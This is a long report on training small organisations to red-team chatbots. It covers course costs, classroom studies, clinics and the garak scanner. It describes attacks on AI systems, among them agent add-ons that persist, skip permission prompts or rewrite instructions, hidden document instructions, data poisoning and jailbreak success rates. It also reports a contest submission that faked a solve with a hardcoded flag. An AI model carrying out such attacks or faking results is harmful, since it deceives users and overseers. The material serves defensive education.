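The free route costs about 60% as much as OffSec's, and nearly all of that cost is staff time. The DEF CON class has the highest fee but the lowest total cost before travel, because it takes so little time. It offers far less practice than the other two. It was held in Las Vegas, and travel costs of more than $1,130 a person would make it more expensive than the free route.

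Free courses save the most money where wages are low. Without travel costs, the free route is cheaper than the DEF CON class only if an hour of staff time costs less than about $32. At $10 an hour, it would cost $4,150, compared with $10,900 for the DEF CON class and $13,695 for OffSec's course. A charity with higher wages might save more by choosing only the labs it needs. If the eight modules of *AI Red Team Academy* take equal time, skipping the two on supply chains and model theft would save the team about 88 hours, or $4,375.

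These totals leave out laptops, failed exams and the cost of covering the employees' normal work. Cover can be the deciding cost for a very small organisation, where 80 hours of training means losing the only manager for two weeks. Subsidised model usage would hardly help, because it is the smallest cost in the example. TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* reports that OpenAI has committed $1 billion in credits for its security programme to defenders with few resources, starting in the United States. The guided training OpenAI has also promised could be more useful to learners than the credits.

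### Claims about coverage and careers

Providers often make claims about their courses that buyers can't check. b3rt0ll0 (2025), writing for Hack The Box, said its training covers 80% of the attack methods in MITRE ATLAS but did not list them. Coverage could mean a lab in which learners carry out an attack, or only a paragraph that mentions it. Nethercott and Douglas suggest that their course helps learners get specialist jobs, but they give no employment figures. In its launch announcement, OffSec (2026) called its certificate "the definitive antidote to superficial understanding" but published no pass rate. These are advertising claims, and they aren't a good reason for a small organisation to pay extra.

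Completion figures would be more informative than enrolment numbers, but they are scarce. An undated Hack The Box badge page showed that 445 people, or 0.02% of its users, had completed the AI Red Teamer path. The company's *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026) reported that thousands had been working through it. These figures don't give a dropout rate, because they may come from different dates and many learners may have still been studying or have wanted only a few modules. Even so, enrolment numbers could greatly overstate how many people finish.

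Practical exams are better evidence of skill than attendance. Candidates for Hack The Box's offensive AI certificate have seven days to attack a simulated company, and *Introducing the new HTB Certified Offensive AI Expert (HTB COAE)* states that they must also write a professional report to pass. Passing shows real ability, but not how much of it came from the course, because an experienced penetration tester might have passed without taking it. A syllabus is weaker evidence still, since it shows only what a course contains and who could take it.

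## Classroom studies and controlled experiments on training

Few researchers have tested, or even observed, people who took a course in AI security testing to find out whether it worked. Their groups have been small, and they have mostly asked learners how capable they felt without checking what they could do.

### Deciding whether to trust an add-on

*An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) describes an activity at the University of Washington in which students decided whether to install add-ons for an AI agent, known as skills. A skill contains written instructions and settings for the agent, and sometimes a small program. Once installed, it stays in effect until the user removes it. The clinic would face a similar decision if someone offered it a skill that let its chatbot send reminders to patients.

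The activity used three useful but risky add-ons. One saves reminders about assignments, but it writes them into the agent's instructions, so text from an assignment could change how the agent behaves in later sessions. Another speeds up routine file maintenance by letting the agent act without asking permission each time. The last keeps the agent running after a work session ends, so it can continue reading the user's to-do list and notes. OWASP, a security nonprofit, includes all three risks in its list for AI agents. The program inside each add-on is harmless, so a student who checks only the code will find nothing wrong.

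Students first inspected each add-on on their own. They wrote down what it contained, what it allowed the agent to do and how that could cause harm, then recommended approving it, requiring changes or rejecting it. Next, they ran a scanner called Agent Audit, which reported one problem in each add-on, and could revise their recommendation before comparing answers in small groups. Wen and colleagues chose this order so that the scanner wouldn't replace the students' judgement. This partly worked, as some students used the scanner's finding to question their first answer, but others just repeated the finding.

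All 22 students did the activity, and 11 volunteered to answer surveys before and after it. Their average confidence rose on all four questions. For example, 3 of the 11 agreed beforehand that they could apply an audit procedure to an add-on, and all 11 agreed afterwards. Their written answers also became more specific. Before the activity, only one respondent mentioned reading an add-on's instructions. Afterwards, six wrote that auditing an add-on means checking how the agent behaves as well as how the code runs.

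The study had no control group, and the half of the class that volunteered may have been keener than the rest. The main limitation is that the survey measured confidence rather than skill. Before the activity, respondents felt most confident about deciding what should happen before someone installs an add-on. But in class, Wen and colleagues found that students tended to call an add-on safe once its code looked clean, which was wrong all three times.

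The worksheets would have been a better measure, because they recorded each student's answer before and after the scan, but the researchers didn't collect them as data. Even with the worksheets, a student who demanded changes to everything would have looked like an expert, because all three add-ons were risky. Including a safe add-on would show whether students can tell safe ones from risky ones.

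### A contest with poisoned data

Capture-the-flag (CTF) contests, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden token, at least produce a result that doesn't depend on how players feel. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) describes two CTF challenges that Kakkad, Chung and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University to teach data poisoning, an attack that corrupts the examples a model learns from.

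Kakkad and colleagues also surveyed 12 professionals, recruited at a conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university alumni platform. None of the 12 mentioned CTFs as a way to keep up with attacks on AI. They relied more on social media, blogs and online courses. The survey also reports that people with a background in security were more concerned about such attacks. This finding is doubtful because, unless the numbering in the printed questionnaire is wrong, it is based on a question about whether machine learning is essential today, which has little to do with concern about attacks.

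A separate group of 15 students, recruited through a poster for security or CTF enthusiasts, tried the challenges. About 93% had played CTFs before. Both challenges were set in a fictional bakery, and students had 15 minutes for each. In the easier one, they typed sentences to train a program that sorts product descriptions, until it was at least 80% confident on six test cases. Twelve of the 15 succeeded. Nobody succeeded in the harder one, where players had to mislead a chatbot that learned from customers' messages into mistaking the bakery's best-selling cookie for another product.

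Most of the students completed the easier challenge, which teaches how the program learns and doesn't involve attacking it. None of them carried out the poisoning attack that the exercise was meant to teach, although about half said 15 minutes was enough time for that challenge. After the exercise, more students still agreed that CTFs are a good way to learn about subjects such as machine learning than had agreed before, and more rejected the idea that machine learning and security are unrelated.

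This is decent evidence that the format can interest people who already like contests, but it doesn't show that the students learned anything, because Kakkad and colleagues didn't test what they knew about poisoning before or after. The solve counts wouldn't help much either, because when nobody solves a challenge, they don't show which players were nearly there and which had no idea where to start.

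### Beginners who work with AI

Two other studies looked at beginners who used AI to attack ordinary software. AI agents could help beginners test chatbots in much the same way.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one undergraduate for almost a year. The student had about six years of experience in operating and engineering computer systems but had never played a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest. After practising on challenges from another contest, the student used an AI agent framework called CAI to attempt five challenges from Austria's national contest. For comparison, 29 people who had tried the same contest filled in a survey, although only 4 to 18 reported on any one challenge.

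| Challenge | Solved by the student | Student's hours | Others' average hours | Student's attempts | Others' average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program exploit (beginner) | Yes | 7 | 1.8 | 19 | 4.4 |
| Web (easy) | Yes | 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Text-message puzzle (easy) | Yes | 1 | 2.3 | 5 | 2.7 |
| Cryptography (medium) | No | 10 | 3.3 | 20 | 2.3 |
| Reverse engineering (hard) | Yes | 4 | 7.7 | 10 | 5.0 |

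The student solved four of the five, usually by trying many more approaches than the others and spending less time on each. Schachner and Wachter sensibly avoid significance tests, because one person is too small a sample. The contestants estimated their own times, and more than half of them used AI to automate some of their work, so the study doesn't compare people using AI with people working without it. The student was also one of the paper's two authors, and the other supervised the thesis the paper came from.

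The study shows that someone with solid computing experience can get through real contest challenges with an agent's help, but someone without that experience, such as a clinic receptionist, might not. The only evidence of learning is the student's own account of gaining confidence and being able to do beginner tasks alone, which nobody checked by taking the agent away. The study relied mostly on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models. With a current model, a beginner would probably solve more challenges, and the number solved would be an even poorer measure of the beginner's own ability.

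Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied many more participants in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*. They ran a contest within CSAW, a student-run security event, and let teams choose how much of the work to leave to AI. The main 2025 contest had 16 challenges. The 17 teams that directed a model through conversation solved 2.7 on average. Two teams built agents that worked without human help and averaged 5.5. Three teams combined both methods and averaged 7.7.

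Xi and colleagues warn against concluding that more automation caused the higher scores, because teams with more experience may have been more likely to build agents. The groups were also very small, and the averages cover only successful teams. Of the 75 teams that enrolled, 38 took part and 22 solved at least one challenge with a valid record of how they did it. In a separate class for beginners, all 18 teams made valid submissions. Those teams had five weeks, live demonstrations and tutorial videos, but also easier challenges that the organisers knew ChatGPT could solve.

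The contest's conversation logs are more useful than its scores because they show how people used the AI. A model labelled 48 conversations, and human reviewers agreed with 12 of the 15 labels they checked. In 29 conversations, which averaged fewer than two rounds, the person mostly asked for answers and let the AI lead. In seven, the person and the AI worked through the problem together over about ten rounds. Participants checked the AI's work in only 19 of the 48 conversations.

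Xi and colleagues rejected one submission with a correct flag because nobody could tell where the flag had come from. The submission contained several genuine steps towards breaking a code, but its final script just printed a flag already written into it. It would have counted as a solve in a contest that checked only the flag.

### Confidence, performance and retained skill

These studies measured confidence, which is what people believe they can do, or performance, which is what they achieve during an exercise with whatever help they have. None measured retained skill, which is what people can still do later on a system they haven't seen before, although this is mostly what a small organisation wants when it pays for training.

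Confidence and caution can be poor guides to behaviour. Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Aware but Unprepared*, gave 61 students in a security class a coding assistant that the researchers had secretly altered to suggest insecure code. The two programming tasks didn't mention security. In the first, 58 students submitted code with weak encryption, and in the second, all but one submitted code with a different flaw. Most had already completed a security course. Of the 31 who had said they distrusted the security of AI-written code, 28 still submitted the weak encryption.

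The study lacked a group that used an unaltered assistant or none, so some students might have made the same mistakes anyway. Afterwards, each student received a report explaining the flaws. Among the 21 whose surveys the researchers could match, the number expressing distrust rose from 10 to 15. That may be a useful start, since all three students who avoided the weak encryption were distrustful. But distrust hadn't protected the other 28, and Park and colleagues didn't set another task to see whether anyone behaved differently after the report.

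Research in other subjects also shows that people can perform better with AI without learning more. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin that randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn something new with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it and didn't finish the original task significantly faster. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes another experiment, with 117 people, in which ChatGPT improved their essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned. It also cites trials with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI help raised scores at first but lowered them once it was removed. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

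Weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, participants who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. But people who struggled may have been more likely to ask, so the help itself may not explain the difference.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a randomised study of students, found that those with access to AI while studying did better on a test and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The effect on learning probably depends a great deal on how people use the help. If so, the 29 CSAW conversations in which participants mostly asked for answers are a bad sign for learning, even where the team captured the flag.

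If an AI agent can reliably find the flaws in the clinic's chatbot, the manager doesn't need to know how to find them. This is a reasonable argument for measuring what people achieve with AI as well as without it. Unaided skill still matters, though, because the manager has to tell the agent what to protect, notice if it never tried the referral letters, and decide whether a reported flaw is real. The students who accepted insecure code had a working program in front of them and didn't think to question it, and a manager could easily make the same mistake with a tidy report from an agent.

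### How instructions change a test

An exercise's results also depend on the instructions testers receive. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 relying on people and 190 on automation. The instructions differed in 13 ways, including their length, how precisely they named a risk and whether they gave examples. Some asked testers only to make the AI behave badly, while others were more than 500 words long.

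The researchers then tested how much these differences matter. They had a model rewrite five real instruction sheets for human testers, covering three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, for example, the broadest version mentioned only physical harm, the middle one mentioned loss of life, and the most precise mentioned making a particular poison. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks for each set, refined them automatically and sent them to five target models, making 22,500 attacks in all. Another model judged the replies, of which 20,812 were usable.

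| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate | Did the researchers assign it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / in some detail / precisely | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% | Yes |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% | No |
| With / without examples | 21.7% / 14.4% | No |
| With / without definitions of harm | 15.1% / 18.7% | No |

The effect of precision depended on the type of harm. The most precise instructions worked best for psychological harm, with a success rate of 22.7%, while the broadest worked best for physical harm and harm to people's autonomy. On average, changing the type of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, close to the 1.31 for changing the target model. The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a frontier model as attacker and then as target.

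The results for examples and definitions are less reliable than the number of attacks suggests. Both features came from the original five sheets, which also differed in many other ways. The experiment therefore compares only a handful of documents, and sending more attacks wouldn't change that. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

The review describes instructions that human testers received, but every success rate in the table comes from an experiment with simulated attackers. People may respond differently. An example might give a model a useful pattern to copy but make a person stop looking for anything else. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations can't replace research with people, and they hope theirs will encourage such research.

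It would therefore be premature for a course to add examples and drop definitions of harm just because the simulated attacks succeeded more often after that change. Attacks can also succeed more often by repeating one trick, as the trial of PISmith and RL-Hammer showed. Without a definition of harm, two testers at the clinic could disagree about whether a vague remark on dosage counts as a failure.

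A safer lesson is that learners should test the same chatbot under differently worded instructions. At the clinic, they might start with a broad request to find anything that could hurt a patient, then look for ways to cancel someone else's appointment. Their report should include the exact instructions, because a test that finds no flaws covers only what the testers were looking for. An instructor could also assign two versions of the instructions at random within a class and compare the flaws each group finds. This would take almost no extra work and would provide the missing evidence from people.

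### Randomised trials and delayed tests

The preprints of 2025 and 2026 seem to include no randomised trial of training in AI security testing, and no study that tested learners again months after such training. Trials may exist elsewhere, but course providers have not advertised any.

The closest controlled experiment to this topic tested a three-minute lesson on threats such as AI-written phishing messages. *Think First, Verify Always* (Aydin, 2025) randomly assigned 151 American adults to this lesson or to one of equal length on passwords, backups and software updates. Everyone then took the same 18-question test. Those who took the lesson on AI threats scored 65.3% on average, compared with 57.4% for the other group, a difference of about one and a half questions. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017).

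The random assignment and the matched lesson make this a better design than any of the classroom studies, but it still can't show that the lesson makes people safer. Participants took the test straight after the lesson, and may have forgotten what they learned by the following week. Aydin also devised both the lesson and the test, and scored some answers by how well they applied the lesson's principles. The largest gain was on ethical questions, where the other group had learned nothing relevant. Recognising a suspicious message is also a different skill from attacking a chatbot to find its weaknesses.

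Studies of security education more widely still often rely on self-reports. *TrainShield* (2026) presents a tool that gives people short lessons when they encounter a risky situation. Users tried it for about two weeks and then rated it around 4 out of 5. The study didn't compare the tool with other training, and the ratings don't measure whether anyone handled a risky situation better.

AI security courses are new, but Wen and colleagues cite two reviews that suggest the courses' lack of good evidence is an old problem in cybersecurity education, the field they came from. In 2020, Švábenský, Vykopal and Čeleda reviewed papers on cybersecurity education from two computing conferences and found that fewer than a third shared reusable teaching materials and none shared data. In 2024, Crabb, Hundhausen and Gebremedhin found that the field in the United States concentrated on content and tools,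 with little rigorous evaluation of teaching methods.

### A trial that would measure skill

A better trial is feasible. Suppose 180 people from different small organisations apply for a 20-hour course in testing chatbots. The organisers draw lots to decide which half takes the course now. The other half takes a general security course of the same length and can take the chatbot course after the trial. Giving both groups a course makes it less likely that extra attention or motivation explains the result. If several colleagues apply together, the organisers should assign them as a group, because they would probably share what they learned.

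Everyone takes a practical test before the course, immediately after it and six months later. Each test uses two chatbots that the participants haven't seen, such as one for a library and one for a plumber. Each chatbot has six planted flaws. For example, a hidden line in an uploaded document might redirect the chatbot, or its booking system might reveal another customer's address. It also has some features that look risky but are safe, so that people who report everything don't get the best score. The organisers should try the chatbots on other people first and adjust them until beginners find some but not all of the flaws, to avoid the result at Carnegie Mellon.

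The chatbots also have to be equally difficult each time. Participants should get them in different orders, so that lower scores caused by a hard chatbot in the last test aren't mistaken for forgetting. The organisers should keep the same version of the underlying model throughout, because an update could remove a flaw. They should also give both groups identical written instructions, since wording may affect what people find.

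Participants test one chatbot with an AI agent and the other without, in random order. The result with the agent better predicts what a clinic would get in practice, while the result without it measures what the person has learned. If the course helps only people working without an agent, it may already be out of date.

The scorers shouldn't know who took which course. Graduates may use terms they learned in class, and a scorer who recognises those terms might be more generous. Participants should therefore report each flaw on a standard form with fields for the steps they took and what happened. The scorers then repeat those steps several times, because an attack that works once may fail on the next try. They count the planted flaws each person found and record false alarms separately.

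Because it counts flaws, such a trial needs far fewer participants than the 2,300 clinics per group in the earlier yes-or-no example. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, it needs about 63 people in each group at the final test. If 30% drop out, it must start with about 90 in each. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many people.

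Dropouts could also make the course look better than it was, if only the keenest graduates come back after six months. The organisers should pay people to take the final test and include those who never finished the course. If each test lasts three hours and participants are paid $50 an hour, all three tests would cost $81,000 for 180 people. A large AI developer could easily afford this, but it would be a lot for a charity.

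Suppose the trained group finds 7 of the 12 flaws right after the course and the other group finds 4. Six months later, the trained group finds 5 and the other group still finds 4. The course's advantage has fallen from three flaws to one, though a survey on the last day of class might have found every learner satisfied. The organisers could then give a short refresher to half of the trained group, again chosen at random, and test whether it restores the lost advantage of two flaws.

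## What people and organisations do after training or free help

Researchers seldom get to observe transfer, which is the use of a skill in real work after training ends. Instead of training its staff, an organisation can borrow someone who already has the skill. Either approach should be judged by what happens afterwards, but few schemes collect that evidence.

### Educators and their chatbots

In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026), Xiao, Wang and colleagues followed 87 people in higher education who took an online course called AI for Learning and built 214 chatbots. The course takes about 36 hours over nine weeks and covers what AI can and can't do, how to write instructions for it and how to judge its answers. It doesn't teach red teaming, so the study shows how people with general AI training test their own chatbots.

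The educators built their bots on Playlab, a nonprofit platform where anyone can create a chatbot by writing instructions in ordinary language. Playlab stores those instructions and every conversation, so the researchers had 1,740 conversations from February 2025 to July 2026. Builders held 713 of them, fellow learners 125 and the bots' intended users 902. Building a bot was an assignment, but releasing it was voluntary, and educators released 36 bots to students, instructors or staff.

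The conversations contained 17,407 messages, too many to label by hand, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two researchers first labelled a random tenth of the bots and conversations independently, settled their disagreements and fixed the definitions. The model then labelled everything, and one researcher checked a tenth of its work, plus extra examples of rare or unstable labels. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For how thoroughly a builder had tested a bot, kappa was 0.93 between the two people and 0.89 between a person and the model. For individual messages, it was 0.89 and 0.71.

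The kappa of 0.71 matters most because the main findings depend on the message labels. If chance alone would produce 65% agreement, that score means the model and the researcher agreed on about 90% of messages, which is good enough for broad patterns. But the researchers pooled the labels for users' messages and bots' replies, so the score doesn't measure how reliably the model recognised attempts at misuse.

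| How the builder tested | Bots | Educators, by their most thorough testing |
|---|---|---|
| Tested and refined the bot repeatedly | 30 (14%) | 20 (23%) |
| Ran a small number of tests | 61 (29%) | 33 (38%) |
| Tried the bot casually | 83 (39%) | 20 (23%) |
| Did little or no testing | 40 (19%) | 14 (16%) |

The median educator held three conversations as a builder, and the five most active educators held half of all builder conversations. Of the bots with any builder conversations, 61% had them all on a single day before release. People may test even less when they aren't completing coursework.

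Xiao and colleagues then compared what builders had tried with what users later did, counting each kind of use once per bot. Builders had tried 91% of the ordinary uses. Users also tried to misuse 14 of the released bots, in 23 combinations of bot and tactic. They asked for answers to their assignments, got bots to write for them, probed the bots' limits, attempted jailbreaks and tried to evade detection. Builders had tried only 6 of those 23 combinations, or 26%. This estimate is rough, with a margin of error from about 13% to 46% if the combinations were independent, but it is still far below 91%.

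Giving away answers made up 38% of the failures in users' conversations, compared with 4% in builders' own. In 92% of these cases, the builder had already instructed the bot not to give direct answers. Users asked eight bots for answers, but builders had tried this on only two of them. The manager of the medical clinic could easily make the same mistake by telling the chatbot never to discuss other patients, booking a few test appointments and assuming the rule works.

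Bots that received more testing didn't fail less often after release. The correlation between the number of test conversations and the failure rate was 0.05, but with only 36 bots the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.28 to 0.37, so testing may have helped somewhat. Builders may also have spent more time on bots with harder jobs, which would hide a benefit. Xiao and colleagues suggest that educators tested the wrong things, which fits the gap between 91% and 26%, though their data can't confirm it.

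The study had no control group and no test before the course, so it can't show whether the course changed anyone's behaviour. It also leaves out educators who enrolled but never built a bot. It is still much better evidence of whether people apply their training than a confidence survey, because it records what people did with systems that others went on to use.

### A syllabus built from failures

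Xiao and colleagues propose using past failures to decide what the next class learns to test. Instructors would collect the ways users misused earlier learners' bots and sort them into categories. Each new learner would hold at least one test conversation in every category. For one failure, the learner would hand in the message that caused it, the bot's reply, the change to the instructions and the new reply to the same message, so the instructor could see whether the change had fixed anything. Playlab keeps no accessible history of changes to a bot's instructions, so learners would have to record the changes themselves.

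This is a sensible plan for common misuse. A list taken from real conversations can show a teacher how students look for shortcuts, which the teacher would have to imagine if told only to "test broadly". The plan would be less useful against rare or new attacks. None of the five kinds of misuse in the study involves a hidden instruction in a document, so a syllabus based only on them would not cover instructions hidden in the clinic's referral letters. Instructors would have to add such attacks from other sources. The method also needs access to users' conversations, which a clinic may have to keep private.

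How instructors present the list could matter as much as what is on it. The course gave educators a template for their bots' instructions, with spaces for details such as the bot's role and its users. Each of these appeared in about 90% of the instructions. The course also taught educators to include worked examples and to make the bot reason step by step, but the template had no space for either. Worked examples appeared in only 31% of the instructions, and step-by-step reasoning in 2%. If the template caused this difference, a test form with a blank line for each kind of attack might achieve more than another lecture, though educators may instead have found those two techniques less useful.

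### Students and volunteers

At university cybersecurity clinics, modelled on those in law and medical schools, supervised students help real clients for free. According to Dakota State University's *DSU celebrates five years of the Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics* (2026), the clinics' international network grew to 60 clinics in eight countries in its first five years, trained more than 3,700 students and served more than 900 organisations. Claremont Graduate University's *The Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics 2025 Highlights* (2026) gives 713 organisations for 2025 alone. If both figures are right, the clinics served only about 200 organisations in the other years combined, so 713 may be a running total.

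*Toward an Empirical Probabilistic Risk Manifestation Model of Organizational Cybersecurity in SMEs* (Nurjahan, Eiler and colleagues, 2026) describes how one clinic assessed 22 small and medium-sized firms over two years. The firms ranged from a one-person business to one with about 200 employees, and each assessment took four to seven weeks. The clinic first agreed with the firm in writing on what its students could do, then interviewed the firm's staff and sent a questionnaire. Together, these covered 93 standard questions. Teams of undergraduates scanned the firm's network, checked its settings and monitored its systems for a short time. Faculty members reviewed every finding before it went into a report with recommended fixes.

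The clinic found 281 weaknesses, or about 13 per firm. Nurjahan and colleagues sorted them into eight groups, such as access control, data protection and equipment tracking, none of which was specific to AI. They calculated that dropping three groups would cut the questions by 45% while keeping the groups that contained 89% of the most serious findings. A shorter questionnaire could help a firm start on its own, but the students found many weaknesses with technical tools, so a firm that only answered the questions could miss some of those serious weaknesses.

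CyberPeace Builders recruits company employees as volunteers instead of students, and Microsoft's *The CyberPeace Institute is helping NGOs defend themselves* puts their number at 1,500. Checking that a stranger is competent and honest is expensive, so the institute recruits security professionals through trusted companies. An NGO first completes an assessment of its needs, then receives a series of short "missions", such as a training session or help writing a policy. Volunteers can also train a few of the NGO's employees, who then train their colleagues.

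The help is usually brief. Paris Peace Forum's *CyberPeace Builders* reports nearly 2,000 hours for more than 300 NGOs, or less than seven hours each on average. A few hours can still be worthwhile. One volunteer told Microsoft that some NGOs had never turned on free protections in products they already used. But seven hours would be tight to properly test a chatbot connected to a client database, because the volunteer would first have to learn how the system works and what it should never do.

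In Britain, regional Cyber Resilience Centres bring together police, public bodies, businesses and universities. SANS, which helps train the students who provide the centres' hands-on help, describes the aim as affordable support for small firms and work experience for future professionals. CyberSmart's *NCRCG 2026 Q2 Report* (2026) puts the network's membership at 33,764. CyberSmart is a security company that supports the network, so it isn't neutral, but its figures also show how scarce hands-on help is. Between April and June 2026, students provided 37 services to 29 firms, or about one firm for every 1,160 members, while remote awareness sessions reached 318 firms. Membership is therefore a poor guide to how many firms had someone examine their systems.

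These schemes mostly offer risk assessments, vulnerability scans, policy reviews and awareness training, and none lists testing clients' AI systems among its services. Those services are a reasonable place to start, since an attacker who can guess an administrator's password doesn't need prompt injection. But about a third of organisations in the World Economic Forum's survey had no process for checking the security of AI tools, so a chatbot test could fill a need. The British students already assess web applications, and a customer-service chatbot is often on the same website. They would need to learn how to judge its replies and how to repeat attacks that work only some of the time.

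### Completion, fixes and incidents

Most schemes measure how much help they give. Professional Security reports that Scotland's Cyber and Fraud Centre provided more than £1.4 million of free training, £45,000 of security check-ups and £500,000 of help with attacks. These figures don't show how many organisations became harder to attack. In Nurjahan and colleagues' model, "outcomes" are consequences that assessors thought could follow from a weakness, such as unauthorised access or financial loss. Their data come from the assessment reports, which contain recommendations but can't show whether the firms later followed them.

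Free help has led to actual fixes in a few cases. A student team at Tufts University found security flaws in a nonprofit's outdated blog and updated it, according to Government Technology. DePaul University asks clients to complete short surveys before and after a project and lets them decide which recommendations to adopt, according to its *Cybersecurity Services Offered*. The surveys could record what clients changed, but a client may wrongly believe that a flaw is fixed.

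An American programme for water utilities has published more about what happened after organisations signed up. The Cyber Readiness Institute, a nonprofit, offers a free course on passwords, software updates, phishing and file storage. It also gave utilities a coach who met regularly with the employee responsible for security. Microsoft's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* reports that 113 utilities expressed interest, 72 began and 43 finished. To finish and receive a certificate, a utility had to submit its security policies and a plan for responding to attacks.

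Microsoft states that 76.7% of utilities with a coach completed the programme, compared with 23.3% of those without one. Cybersecurity Dive repeated the comparison. Cleaveland (2026) used it in *Project Kaleidoscope* to argue that free tools are not enough and that small organisations need people to help them. Cleaveland chairs the university clinics' network and so has an interest in the conclusion. The two percentages can't be completion rates, because they don't produce the reported total.

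| | With a coach | Without a coach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| Finished, if the percentages are completion rates | 46 | 3 | 49 |
| Finished, if they are shares of all finishers | 33 | 10 | 43 |

Only the last row matches the 43 that finished, and the two percentages add up to 100, so they are probably shares of the finishers. In that case, 55% of utilities with a coach completed the programme, compared with 83% of those without one. The difference could be chance, because only 12 utilities went without a coach, and those that declined help may have been more confident from the start. The pilot therefore doesn't show that coaching did harm, but it doesn't support the claim that coaching tripled completion either.

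The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Resiliency for Water Utilities Pilot Interim Report* gives better evidence for coaching. Completion rates were 72% in an earlier pilot with coaches and 11% and 41% in two without them. The participants may have differed in other ways, but one water utility's representative said she finished only because she felt accountable to the coach. Course design also mattered. Several learners stopped 84% of the way through, apparently because the last module started with a lesson titled "Congratulations", which the institute decided to move to the end.

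A utility that finishes the training may still not have fixed its weaknesses. In a survey with 57 responses, roughly nine in ten respondents said they were likely to act on the training. The obstacles they most often said might stop them were a lack of security staff (26 responses) and a lack of money (24). No surveyed utility reported a ransomware attack during the pilot, but that is weak evidence that the training protected them. If 1% of similar utilities suffered an attack in a year, there would be about a 56% chance that a group of 57 had none, even if the training had no effect.

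Fixes are much easier to measure than incidents. A student team could return six months after an assessment, repeat the checks and report the share of weaknesses that were gone. To find out how many fixes the assessment caused, the scheme could also assess some organisations on its waiting list but not tell them about minor flaws until the second visit. It would have to report serious flaws at once, because it would be wrong to leave a client exposed for the sake of a study.

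### Help for a ten-person charity

Suppose a charity with ten employees has a chatbot that answers questions about benefits and can look up clients' case notes. The charity could train its office manager to test the chatbot or ask a university clinic for help. The free course and labs described earlier take about 80 hours, or 40 weeks at two hours a week, and the manager might not have the computing skills to start. A clinic like the one Nurjahan and colleagues studied would finish in four to seven weeks. The clinic would therefore be faster, provided it had a place for the charity and a supervisor who knew how to test AI.

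Training has an advantage after the visitors leave, because a trained manager could test the chatbot again whenever it changes. The charity's supplier might update the model in March, and somebody might connect the chatbot to the donor database in June, which would leave a report from January out of date. But a small charity's skills can depend on one person. If an employee has a 20% chance of leaving each year, the chance that the trained manager is still there after three years is about 51%. Training two people would raise the chance of keeping at least one to about 76%, assuming they leave independently, but would double the training hours.

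If a visiting student team changes the case-note system so that the chatbot can open only the current client's file, that limit will keep working after the students and the manager have gone. A monthly check of the chatbot probably won't last, because it depends on employees remembering to do it. Visitors should therefore use their limited time to change the system first, then leave a short list of tests with the expected results, so that a new manager can repeat them without taking the whole course.

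The charity also needs someone to call when a test fails. In Aspen Digital's *States Are Leading on Cyber Volunteering* (2025), two organisers of volunteer schemes say that the quality of help varies and recommend better handovers to lasting support, for example from a company that manages the organisation's computers. CyberSmart describes a British IT provider that sent nine customers to the students for independent assessments, then used the results to discuss what further support those customers needed. This arrangement suits a charity that already pays such a provider, although many providers may not know how to fix a chatbot either.

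Courses in AI security testing may therefore do more good by training the people who visit charities than by training the charities' own staff. Suppose four students each spend 80 hours on the free material and then together assess 11 organisations in a year, the average rate at the clinic that Nurjahan and colleagues studied. That is about 29 hours of training per organisation, compared with 80 if each organisation trained one of its own employees. The clinic will have to train new students as others graduate, but its supervisors can keep the test cases and teach the next group. The charity's manager would need to learn much less, mainly what the chatbot must never reveal, which changes call for a new test and whom to ask for one.

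## How open-source testing toolkits work and who can use them

A student team testing a charity's chatbot can use a toolkit instead of inventing its own attacks. One of the best known is garak, a scanner from the chipmaker NVIDIA and outside contributors. The project aims to "lift the LLM security poverty line", according to its home page, NVIDIA's *garak*. Anyone can download garak for free, but a tester still has to connect it to the right system, pay for the model's replies and work out what the results mean.

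### One scan with garak

Suppose a tester scans the medical clinic's appointment chatbot with garak. The tool has no windows or buttons, so the tester installs and runs it by typing commands.

The tester first connects garak to the target. For a commercial model, this requires the service's name, the model's name and an access key. But a scan of the bare model would leave out the clinic's instructions and its booking calendar. To include them, the tester uses garak's general connector for web services and describes the chatbot's interface in a short configuration file. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the tool works with anything from a bare model to a full application with filters and other software.

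Next, the tester chooses probes. garak has more than 190 and runs all the active ones by default. These include tests for jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leaks and false claims, and choosing only the relevant ones can save a lot of time. Many probes send a fixed list of prompts, while others adapt to the target. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, describe an adaptive probe that uses a small attacking model trained on conversations in which earlier chatbots misbehaved. The attacking model writes each new message in response to the target's last answer.

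garak can also alter a prompt before sending it, using a component called a buff. A buff might paraphrase the prompt, translate it or encode it, which helps show whether a defence recognises a request or only its usual wording. By default, garak collects five replies to each prompt, since a model's answers vary.

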